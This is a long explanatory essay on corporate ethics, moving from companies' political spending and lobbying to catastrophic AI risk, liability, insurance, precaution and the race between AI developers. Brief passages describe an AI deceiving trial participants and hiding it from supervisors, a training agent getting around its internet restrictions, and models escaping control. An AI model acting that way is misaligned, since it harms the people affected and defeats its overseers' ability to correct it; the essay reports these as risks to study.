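American law gives companies much more freedom than Néron would. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to offer it on cable television shortly before primary elections. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts out of their general funds. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four.

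The majority held that the government may not suppress political speech because of the speaker's identity or wealth, and that voters should judge for themselves what is true. It thought spending independent of a candidate does not lead to corruption, since the spender and the candidate have not arranged a favour in return. The Court did not reconsider the limits on direct contributions to candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules.

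One of the majority's arguments is that a ban on public advertising could give the largest firms an even greater advantage, because wealthy corporations could still lobby officials in private while smaller ones might not have the money to do so. This is a good reason to examine all the ways firms buy influence, but it does not show that allowing another makes influence more equal.

In a dissent that Néron quotes, Justice Stevens argued that corporations are "uniquely equipped to seek laws that favor their owners". He worried that unrestricted election spending would allow especially destructive rent seeking. His concern is close to Néron's own because it covers damage to the economy as well as unfairness to other voters.

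The ruling settles what Congress may punish but leaves open what a company ought to do. A newspaper may have a legal right to publish a cruel story about a grieving family and still be wrong to publish it. The majority's reasoning also leaves a large role for moral criticism. If the public is to judge corporate speech, people must be free to call a campaign against a smoke tax selfish or misleading.

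Some states are trying to turn the idea of a limited licence into law. Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November 2026 with 65 per cent of the vote, according to *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* (Winger, 2026). *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that the initiative redefines the powers the state grants to corporations so that those powers no longer include spending on elections. A company that breaks the rule can lose privileges such as limited liability, which protects owners from having to pay its debts.

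The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that opponents sued on election night. Tom Moore, who devised the plan's legal theory, says that a state creates corporations from nothing and need not give them the power to spend money on politics. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, replies that a state cannot make corporations give up constitutional rights in exchange for the benefits of incorporation. Montana may well lose, because *Citizens United* contains much the same argument as Smith's.

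Smith's objection does not affect the moral version of the argument, under which firms should restrain themselves but are not threatened with punishment. The moral version is also more selective than Montana's measure, which covers nonprofits and trade associations. Montana's measure would stop an environmental charity from paying to promote a ballot measure on smoke, as well as a steelmaker from paying to oppose it.

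### From testimony to secret money

The arguments for and against corporate political activity apply differently to different kinds of it.

| Activity | Main argument for it | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Public testimony | Legislators get facts, and affected people get a hearing | The firm's figures may be misleading |
| Paid lobbying | Busy legislators get expert help | Firms can pay for private access that other people cannot afford |
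| Election spending | Voters hear more views, and US law protects it | Firms help to choose the people who will regulate them |
| Undisclosed funding | Donors avoid retaliation | Nobody can tell whose interests a message serves |

The equality objection is about how firms lobby, while Néron's licence argument is about what they lobby for. The equality objection hardly applies to testimony that anyone may give, but it applies strongly to election spending, even for a good cause. Under the licence argument, a steelmaker is wrong to testify against a good smoke tax, even in public, at no cost and with accurate figures, but the argument gives no reason to object if he spends a fortune supporting the tax. Both objections apply to a firm that pays to elect opponents of the tax.

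According to Lyon, American election spending by groups outside the candidates' own campaigns has grown quickly since *Citizens United*, rising nearly sevenfold between the 2010 and 2020 election cycles to about $3.3 billion. Most of it came from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a company can give to a nonprofit that does not have to, and the nonprofit can pass the money on to a super PAC under its own name.

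Secrecy undermines the best reasons for letting firms take part. A legislator who receives a steelmaker's estimate of job losses can allow for the company's interest in the result, but not if the estimate comes from a group called Citizens for Affordable Homes and she does not know who funds the group.

But the fear of retaliation has some basis. In 2021 Senator Ted Cruz warned chief executives who had taken political positions he disliked that his party might not take their calls when they needed "a tax break or a regulatory change". In *Citizens United*, the Court left room to exempt a group from disclosure if it can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. A narrow exception like this seems better than letting every donor stay anonymous.

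### Corporate political responsibility

Lyon, Delmas and colleagues (2018), in *CSR Needs CPR*, propose that people who judge a company's social and environmental conduct should also judge its political activity. They define corporate political responsibility as disclosing political activity and advocating policies that benefit society and the environment. They ask firms to report what they lobby for, including through trade associations, and to lobby in line with their public commitments.

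The chief executives of Dow Chemical and Corning signed an open letter urging the United States to stay in the Paris climate agreement. At the same time, their companies supported a lobbying group pressing the government to leave. Disclosure would make such double-dealing much easier to spot. Lyon and colleagues cite a study of 100 of the world's largest corporations, in which nearly half provided no information about their political involvement.

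Disclosure may not change what firms do, however, because investors sometimes reward political spending when they find out about it. In research that Lyon describes, share prices rose when companies' gifts to the Republican Governors Association accidentally became public, but fell after similar revelations about another conservative group.

A firm can also become consistent by abandoning its commitments. Suppose a steelmaker has promised to cut his smoke but quietly lobbies against a smoke tax. If he withdraws the promise and announces his opposition to the tax, he is no longer a hypocrite, but the town is no better off, except that his neighbours now know whom they have to persuade.

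Lyon's later account addresses the firm that opposes regulation openly. It adds a level of responsibility above transparency and accountability, based on Heath's theory, under which firms should not use political influence to make market failures worse. But this requires companies to judge which policies are good for society. Masconale and Sepe (2025), in *Economic and Political Objections to “Moral Capitalism”*, warn that even well-meant corporate causes can let powerful shareholders bypass democratic processes. The danger is smaller when a firm only refrains from blocking a rule about its own smoke than when it campaigns on every issue its owners care about.

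It is also unclear how much a firm should be willing to lose. Lyon and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect firms to support policies that put them at a significant financial disadvantage. They would not expect a coal company to support an end to coal mining, but they might ask an oil company to support limits on greenhouse gases from fracking, because the extra cost would be small. That is a sensible prediction about what companies will do, but it does not show that a coal company may fight a good law. If firms only had to accept rules that cost them little, they would be free to oppose many of the rules that matter most to their neighbours.

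## What changes when the harm is catastrophic or its probability is unknown?

The harm from a steelmaker's smoke is certain and mostly modest, and the steelmaker could pay for it. The systems of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, might never do serious harm, but they might also help terrorists build a biological weapon, and the damage could then be more than any company could pay for.

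### A cost that may never arrive

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls this risk a negative externality because developers create it but do not bear it. A risk is a cost even in years when nothing goes wrong. The furnace with a one in a hundred chance of exploding, for example, cost at least 500 a year to insure.

Many of the people at risk never chose to use AI. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company without harming its own developer or user. Customers therefore have less reason to insist on safe AI than on a safe toaster, which is most likely to burn its owner. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable but held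 developers and governing bodies most responsible for reducing the risks.

Suppose one developer's systems have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $20 trillion. (For comparison, Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.) The expected cost is the loss multiplied by its probability, or $20 billion a year. The developer has $400 billion to lose. A court could take no more than that, so the developer's expected liability is 0.1% of $400 billion, or $0.4 billion a year, which is 2% of the expected cost.

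Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay for the harm it may cause, so the threat of liability deters it too little. If a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of catastrophe, it might save the world $10 billion a year in expected losses but save the developer only $0.2 billion. A developer that cares only about profit will not adopt it. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, the developer's expected liability would be zero.

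Bargaining and taxes have problems too. If the loss fell evenly on eight billion people, each would face an expected cost of $2.50 a year, too little to make anyone bargain. A tax would be hard to set. Weil notes that economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fairly well, but that it is much less clear how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to the risk. He thinks lawsuits are a better fit for AI, because victims could often trace the harm to a particular system.

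### Paying for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to make companies pay earlier. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of a victim's compensation. Weil would have them award these after a near miss, a smaller harm that the company can pay for but that could easily have been a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system running a risky drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

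In the $20 trillion example, ordinary liability leaves a gap of $19.6 billion a year. If the chance of a near miss is 10% each year, charging the developer $196 billion in damages for each one would close the gap. Halving the risks of both a near miss and a catastrophe would then save the developer an expected $10 billion a year, so it would pay $1 billion for the safety measure.

The rarer near misses are, the larger the award has to be. If *q* is the yearly chance of a near miss, the developer can pay enough only if

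$19.6 billion/*q* ≤ $400 billion, which means *q* ≥ 4.9%.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes the same point with ratios. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. The developer in the example needs 49 near misses for every catastrophe. A start-up with $20 billion that created the same risk would need 999, or about one near miss every year.

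The proposal can also fail if near misses and catastrophes have different causes. Suppose the developer finds a cheap way to halve the chance of near misses that does nothing to prevent catastrophes. It saves $9.8 billion a year in expected damages without reducing the main danger. A court that noticed this would have to raise the award to $392 billion, nearly everything the developer has. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes the proposal, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate near misses without doing much about the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. Awards this large would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses.

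American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts can make the change he wants, but legislation is more likely to bring it about. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate reliable.

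Weil also wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way. Without strict liability, victims have to prove negligence, which courts define narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether he needed such a large car. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. This worry is weaker for a catastrophe that nobody could fully insure against.

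### What insurers can and cannot do

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes liability rules for frontier AI developers modeled on those for the American nuclear industry, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits operators' liability and requires them to carry insurance. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims could claim only from the developer, the law would cap its liability, and it would have to buy insurance.

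Weil objects that the cap leaves the public with the rest of the risk. He argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, likewise point out that a limit on liability does not limit the harm. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. But in the example, a $200 billion cap would halve expected liability, from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion. Trout also says the cap should be well above what developers could pay by themselves, which here means more than $400 billion.

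No private insurer could offer that much coverage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. In the example, a $20 billion policy adds just $20 million a year to expected payments, so insurance can make a large difference only if insurers change how developers behave.

Insurers sometimes work to prevent the losses they cover. Fire insurers lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down, so they backed the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories. American nuclear operators later formed a mutual insurer, which they own and which requires them to join an institute that inspects their plants. But operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, and some cyber insurers have helped clients hide damaging information. Trout concludes that insurance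 reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care.

Trout, who now works for an AI insurer that did not fund this research, was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem for the largest AI companies, since they could survive a claim of $20 billion. He worries more about competition, overconfident founders and the fact that safety research also helps rivals that did not pay for it. His conclusion depends on the size of the loss, because a company with $400 billion can pay a claim of $20 billion, but no company can pay $20 trillion.

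Trout recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, which they could not buy from their own subsidiaries. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell that much, which would push the developers to form a mutual insurer. Each would then have a financial interest in how carefully the others worked.

By 2026 Weil, too, favoured compulsory insurance, but only for harms that insurers can pay for. An insurer could no more pay a $16 trillion claim than the developer could, so its premium would hardly reflect that risk. He relies partly on the same precautions, such as better security, containment and monitoring, working against both large and small harms. He thinks a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face revealed the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. That overlap is plausible for security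 failures, but less so for a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

Developers could also share liability for a catastrophe that any of them caused. Five developers with $400 billion each could together pay $2 trillion, or a tenth of the loss. The one responsible would still lose only its $400 billion, but the other four would have a reason to watch it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests combining shared liability with a mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on part of the risk.

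### Charging for the risk itself

A government could instead charge developers an annual fee for uninsurable risks. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes compulsory government cover, with fees based on each developer's risk. Officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method that rewards honest answers. The fee is in effect a Pigouvian tax. In the example it would be $19.6 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer about $10 billion a year, whether or not a near miss occurred.

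Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list catastrophic risk among AI's external costs. They argue that taxes can discourage harmful activity, redistribute AI's costs and gains, and fund oversight. They also warn that some harms are hard to measure and that companies may move to places with lower taxes. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but under a tax on it, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same if they used the same amount. Such a tax might still be worthwhile if it funded inspectors who could identify which developers were careless.

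Another option, discussed in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), is to require a developer to set aside a deposit before it deploys a system. The developer recovers the money only once the system has proved safe. The larger the deposit, the more valuable a system must be to be worth deploying. Unlike a lawsuit, a deposit does not depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe to collect damages.

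The table compares several of these arrangements in the $20 trillion example.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost to the developer | Share of the $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Liability capped at $200 billion | $0.2 billion | 1% |
| Ordinary liability | $0.4 billion | 2% |
| Ordinary liability plus $20 billion of insurance | $0.42 billion | 2.1% |
| Liability shared by five equal developers | $0.4 billion, plus $1.6 billion for its rivals | 2%, or 10% for the industry |
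| Punitive damages, near misses 1% likely | At most $4.4 billion | 22% |
| Punitive damages, near misses 10% likely | $20 billion | 100% |
| Ordinary liability plus a fee of $19.6 billion | $20 billion | 100% |

Without waiting for a legislature to adopt any of them, a developer can use the full $20 billion as an internal price when it decides how much to spend on safety, just as the steelmaker could tell his engineers to count the smoke damage as a cost.

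### Developers would suffer too

Some people doubt that the risk of AI killing everybody is an external cost, because it would kill the developers too, which already gives them a strong reason to be careful. On this view, the problem is that we don't know what AI will do, and the remedy is research rather than a tax.

But developers weigh their own loss against their own gain. Suppose 5,000 people own or work for the company, and each values their own life at $20 million. That adds $100 billion to the $400 billion the company could lose, so their expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. They would gain from any project that earned them more than $0.5 billion a year, even though its expected cost to the world is $20 billion.

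Ignorance is a large part of the problem, and it has the same cause as the rest. A company that bears 2.5% of the cost has too little reason to reduce that cost or to find out how large it is.

### Counting the benefits

AI may also benefit people who do not pay for it, for example by leading to cures that other companies can copy. Anyone who counts external costs has to count these benefits too. Trout sees these benefits as a reason to keep insurance affordable. Weil would rather subsidise the kinds of AI that produce them, because letting all developers ignore their risks also rewards developers whose AI produces few benefits.

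Suppose the developer's systems bring outsiders $30 billion of benefits a year. That is more than the $20 billion of expected harm, so outsiders as a group are better off with the systems than without them. But this net benefit does not justify refusing to spend $1 billion on halving the risk, because with that spending outsiders would keep their $30 billion and avoid $10 billion of expected harm.

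A developer may say that caution would delay the benefits. A three-month delay would cost outsiders a quarter of one year's benefits, or $7.5 billion, but if it halved the risk permanently, it would save $10 billion in every later year. A longer delay that achieved little would be a mistake. The developer's market power is unlikely to change these conclusions, since the second-best argument matters less when the external cost is large.

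### Whose estimate?

All these calculations assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but nobody knows the real figure. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than $100 billion of damage or more than a million deaths, a much lower threshold than $20 trillion. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

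The expected cost in the example is $2 billion a year if the true chance is 0.01%, and $200 billion a year if it is 1%. A developer that is allowed to choose its own figure can therefore justify almost anything. Developers know more about their systems than outsiders, but they also gain the most from a low estimate, so they should supply the evidence and let somebody else judge it.

Good intentions would not solve this problem. Suppose a new system would bring the world $8 billion a year, not counting the risk that it causes a $20 trillion catastrophe. It is worth deploying only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 0.04%. If the true chance is 0.1%, nobody should deploy it. But if each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it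 is about 65%.

Trout calls this the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. He adds that the company most willing to build powerful systems quickly is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. So a developer should doubt its own estimate if it is the only one that thinks a system is safe, unless it has evidence that the others lack. But if every developer had a veto, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the world would lose some useful systems.

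### What precaution adds

A harm may be possible even when its probability is unknown. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. He also argues that decision-makers should not ignore signs of danger just because those signs fall short of scientific proof.

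Expected cost can account for some of this uncertainty. If half the experts put the chance at 0.01% and half at 1%, the average is 0.505%, and the expected cost is about $101 billion a year. Almost all of that comes from the 1% estimates, so a developer cannot ignore them just because other experts disagree.

But Hansson points out that averages are a safe guide only when many similar cases even out. A government that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are not can be fairly sure that requiring them will save lives. Averages are not a safe guide to nuclear war or the worst AI catastrophes, because there are no similar cases to even them out.

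Precaution matters most when a step is irreversible and we could learn more by waiting. Suppose a system would bring the world $25 billion a year, but nobody could withdraw it after release. Its yearly chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, and a year of testing would show which. Releasing it now brings an average net benefit of $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over ten years. If the developer tests it first and releases it only if the chance is zero, the world has a 50% chance of gaining $25 billion a year for nine years, an average benefit of $112.5 billion.

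Waiting is much better, even though immediate release passes the expected-cost test. If the developer could withdraw the system after the test, releasing it now would be slightly better than waiting, at $117.5 billion. Developers should therefore be especially careful about steps they cannot undo, such as publishing a model so that anyone can copy and run it.

### Risk without consent

Even if the estimate is right and the benefits are larger, most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Hansson recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights must be for imposing it not to violate those rights. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive a car through a town. Nozick thought that a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights has no minimum size for harms that are certain, so a minimum probability for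 uncertain harms is also hard to justify.

Another answer is that people may impose some risks if they compensate anyone who is harmed. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy holds that some risks require consent and others do not, and that there is a duty to compensate in at least some cases. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds significant practical problems with both cut-offs and compensation. Compensation fails for a catastrophe because nobody could pay it and there might be no survivors to compensate.

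Requiring everyone's permission is not possible either, since one refusal could block any activity that imposes risk. Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but they all gain from being allowed to drive. A society that gave its workers nearly all the dangerous jobs but very few of the benefits would not meet this condition.

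Frontier AI probably fails it too, at least for now. Somebody who gets almost nothing from AI bears the same $2.50 share of the expected cost as a shareholder who may become rich. The developer could pay everybody $2.50 a year, but few parents would think this gave it the right to endanger their children. Spreading the gains through taxes would help, and so would cheap treatments for diseases that kill many people in poor countries. Elections can partly replace individual consent, but American voters cannot consent for Kenyans.

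A developer also cannot justify taking a risk by pointing out afterward that nothing went wrong. Hansson describes an engineer who does not reinforce a bridge before a heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say that she acted wrongly.

### What a developer still owes

A developer cannot promise to pay for the harm afterwards, so it has to meet its duty beforehand, mainly through prevention. It should adopt every safety measure that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, counting harm to everyone. In the example, that includes the measure that costs $1 billion and saves the company only $0.2 billion.

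A firm should also disclose what it knows about the risk. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document their safety decisions from the earliest stages, because a model could escape or be stolen before anyone releases it. They cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Near misses are especially important to report because they are some of the best evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. However, a developer should share instructions for building a weapon only with trusted evaluators.

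Next, the developer should submit to outside judgement of the risk. Weil compares auditors whom developers choose and pay to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer is a better judge of risks it can afford to cover, because its own money is at stake. A public body or an independent panel would have to judge larger risks. The developer should accept an unfavourable verdict even if it disagrees, because an overoptimistic developer would disagree too.

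Sometimes no available precaution is good enough. Weil thinks the responsible choice may then be to hold a model back until safety techniques improve. The paprika seller was in a similar position, since no payment could make up for poisoning a child. A developer should abstain if independent judges expect a system to do more harm than good even with reasonable precautions, or if nobody can credibly estimate a catastrophic risk and the step is irreversible. Abstaining may cost the developer far more than a filter costs a steelmaker, and a less careful rival may release a similar system anyway.

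## Does the race between AI developers excuse them?

Leading AI developers generally accept that their systems could cause a catastrophe. One of their main reasons for building them anyway is that somebody else will, perhaps with less care. If so, a developer that stopped would lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer.

### The case for staying

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others copy its methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to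 tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

OpenAI puts more weight on competition itself. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

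The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more guarded case in 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that outcome, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. In his view, benefits such as better medicine do not currently justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it anyway.

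Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a company at the frontier can do some things better than outsiders can. It can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, set an example in testing for danger, and give governments credible evidence when they consider regulation or a pause. The whole argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Other developers will build similar systems whether or not this one does.
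2. By staying at the frontier, this developer can make everybody's systems safer.
3. That gain outweighs the risk from its own systems and from any extra speed it causes among its rivals.
4. So people are safer if it stays.

### When staying makes things worse

The third step is the hardest to establish. Suppose that without one developer, its rivals would have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Competition from the developer speeds them up and raises that risk to 1.25%. Its research and example then cut the rivals' risk by 30%, to 0.875%, and its own systems add 0.1 percentage points. The total is 0.975%, so the world is slightly safer with the developer than without it.

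If the developer cuts its rivals' risk by 25% instead, the total risk is about 1.04%, and everybody would have been safer without the developer. It would have to cut their risk by 28% to leave the total unchanged. For a catastrophe that costs $20 trillion, the difference between the two results is $12.5 billion a year in expected losses, but nobody can measure a company's influence on its rivals precisely enough to tell which result applies.

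Amodei admits there is a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race towards superintelligence too. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

Both men accept that a company can set an example from second place, so an argument for staying near the frontier doesn't by itself justify leading it. If the developer in the example followed closely behind and raised its rivals' risk only to 1.1%, it would need to cut that risk by 18% to break even. Anthropic now pushes the frontier, and Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought it had committed not to. He adds that the company had taken costly steps to hold back in the past.

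The danger from authoritarian states is a better reason for American developers not to all stop at once than for any one of them to keep going. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped, another would probably take its place.

Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every developer can make the same argument, because each may believe it is more careful than its competitors. In a group of five developers, four can truthfully say that another is less careful. The relevant comparison is with the companies that would get a developer's customers, researchers and chips if it left. Carlsmith says that anyone who imagines the industry without Anthropic should also imagine what its staff would do instead. Some might do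 safety research for governments or non-profits.

A developer is also a poor judge of its own carefulness. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but Anthropic also stands to make a lot of money from the belief that the world is safer with it in the race.

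Carlsmith considers whether a developer should follow the policy it would want all developers to follow, which would be to stop. He rejects this because some developers say they will continue whatever the others do. That is a good reason not to expect much from one developer stopping by itself. But it does not apply to rivals who would stop if others did, and a developer can identify those rivals only by offering to stop if they do.

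### Justification or excuse?

If all four steps are true, the developer has a justification, like a fire crew that burns down a barn to stop a fire from reaching a village. The crew does nothing wrong if the fire was coming and there was no better way to stop it, but it still owes the farmer an explanation and probably compensation for the barn.

If the third step is false, the developer can have at most an excuse. An honest mistake may reduce the blame, though not by much if the developer avoided evidence that would have corrected it. Another developer might know it is making the world less safe but say its investors would leave if it stopped. Competitive pressure was a weak excuse even for a steelmaker, and the possible harm from AI is far worse.

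The justification also depends on what rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the winner of an AI race might consider its own system worse than no system, and release it only because it thought a rival's would be worse still. Just as the fire crew may not keep burning barns after the rain has come, such a company would have no reason to continue if its rivals agreed to stop.

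Some companies have written a version of the argument into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

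A clause like this makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model gains little from a second model that also provides them. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, each model adds to the total risk. Suppose a rival's model has a 0.2% chance of escaping each year, and safeguards cut the chance for the developer's own model from 0.1% to 0.05%. Dropping the safeguards raises the total from 0.25% to 0.3%, and would add about the same amount however careless the rival was. OpenAI's condition about overall risk, if the company applied it honestly, would rule out dropping them.

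### What happened when developers slowed down

Two companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026. One was OpenAI, which paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

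Amodei announced that Anthropic, with no incident prompting it, had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He wrote that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work (making models behave as intended) and the security of its model weights, the files anyone would need to copy the model. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

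Lifland (2026) gives a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. His group, the AI Futures Project, modelled how several measures would affect the arrival of more powerful AI.

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before each new model may help with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
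| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The results for the waiting periods assume developers observe them throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that requires the longer one. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The model also measures only time, so the delay could still do a lot of good if Anthropic used it to make its weights much harder to steal.

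These events weaken the claim that a developer cannot slow down alone. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work for 11 days and was still a leading developer afterwards. Leaving the race for good may only help a company's rivals, but that does not excuse the company from pausing for a few weeks when it has found a serious fault.

They also show how little a single company can achieve. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and neither company's measures come close to gaining that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

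### How rivals might come to trust each other

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI in 2019, described careful AI development as a collective action problem, like the one between the two polluting firms. They identified five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if nobody cooperates, little to lose by being careful alone, and little to gain by being the only careless one.

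The payoffs from that game can show how these interact. Each developer earns 3 if both are careful and 2 if neither is, while one that is careful alone earns 0 and its careless rival earns 5. Now suppose that liability or the loss of wary customers cuts the 5 to 2.5. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful pays better when

3*p* > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.8.

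So each developer has to be at least 80% sure that the other will be careful. If being careful alone earned 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because governments bought only from careful developers, 50% would be enough. Amodei's proposal that every company give outside evaluators access much like an employee's could raise *p* itself, because each company would know more about what the others were doing.

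Urging developers to slow down does not change these numbers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it but no developer paused.

### An agreement the law may forbid

The obvious solution is for developers to agree to slow down together, but this might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. In June 2026 Felstead quoted a statement from Anthropic that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause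 looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

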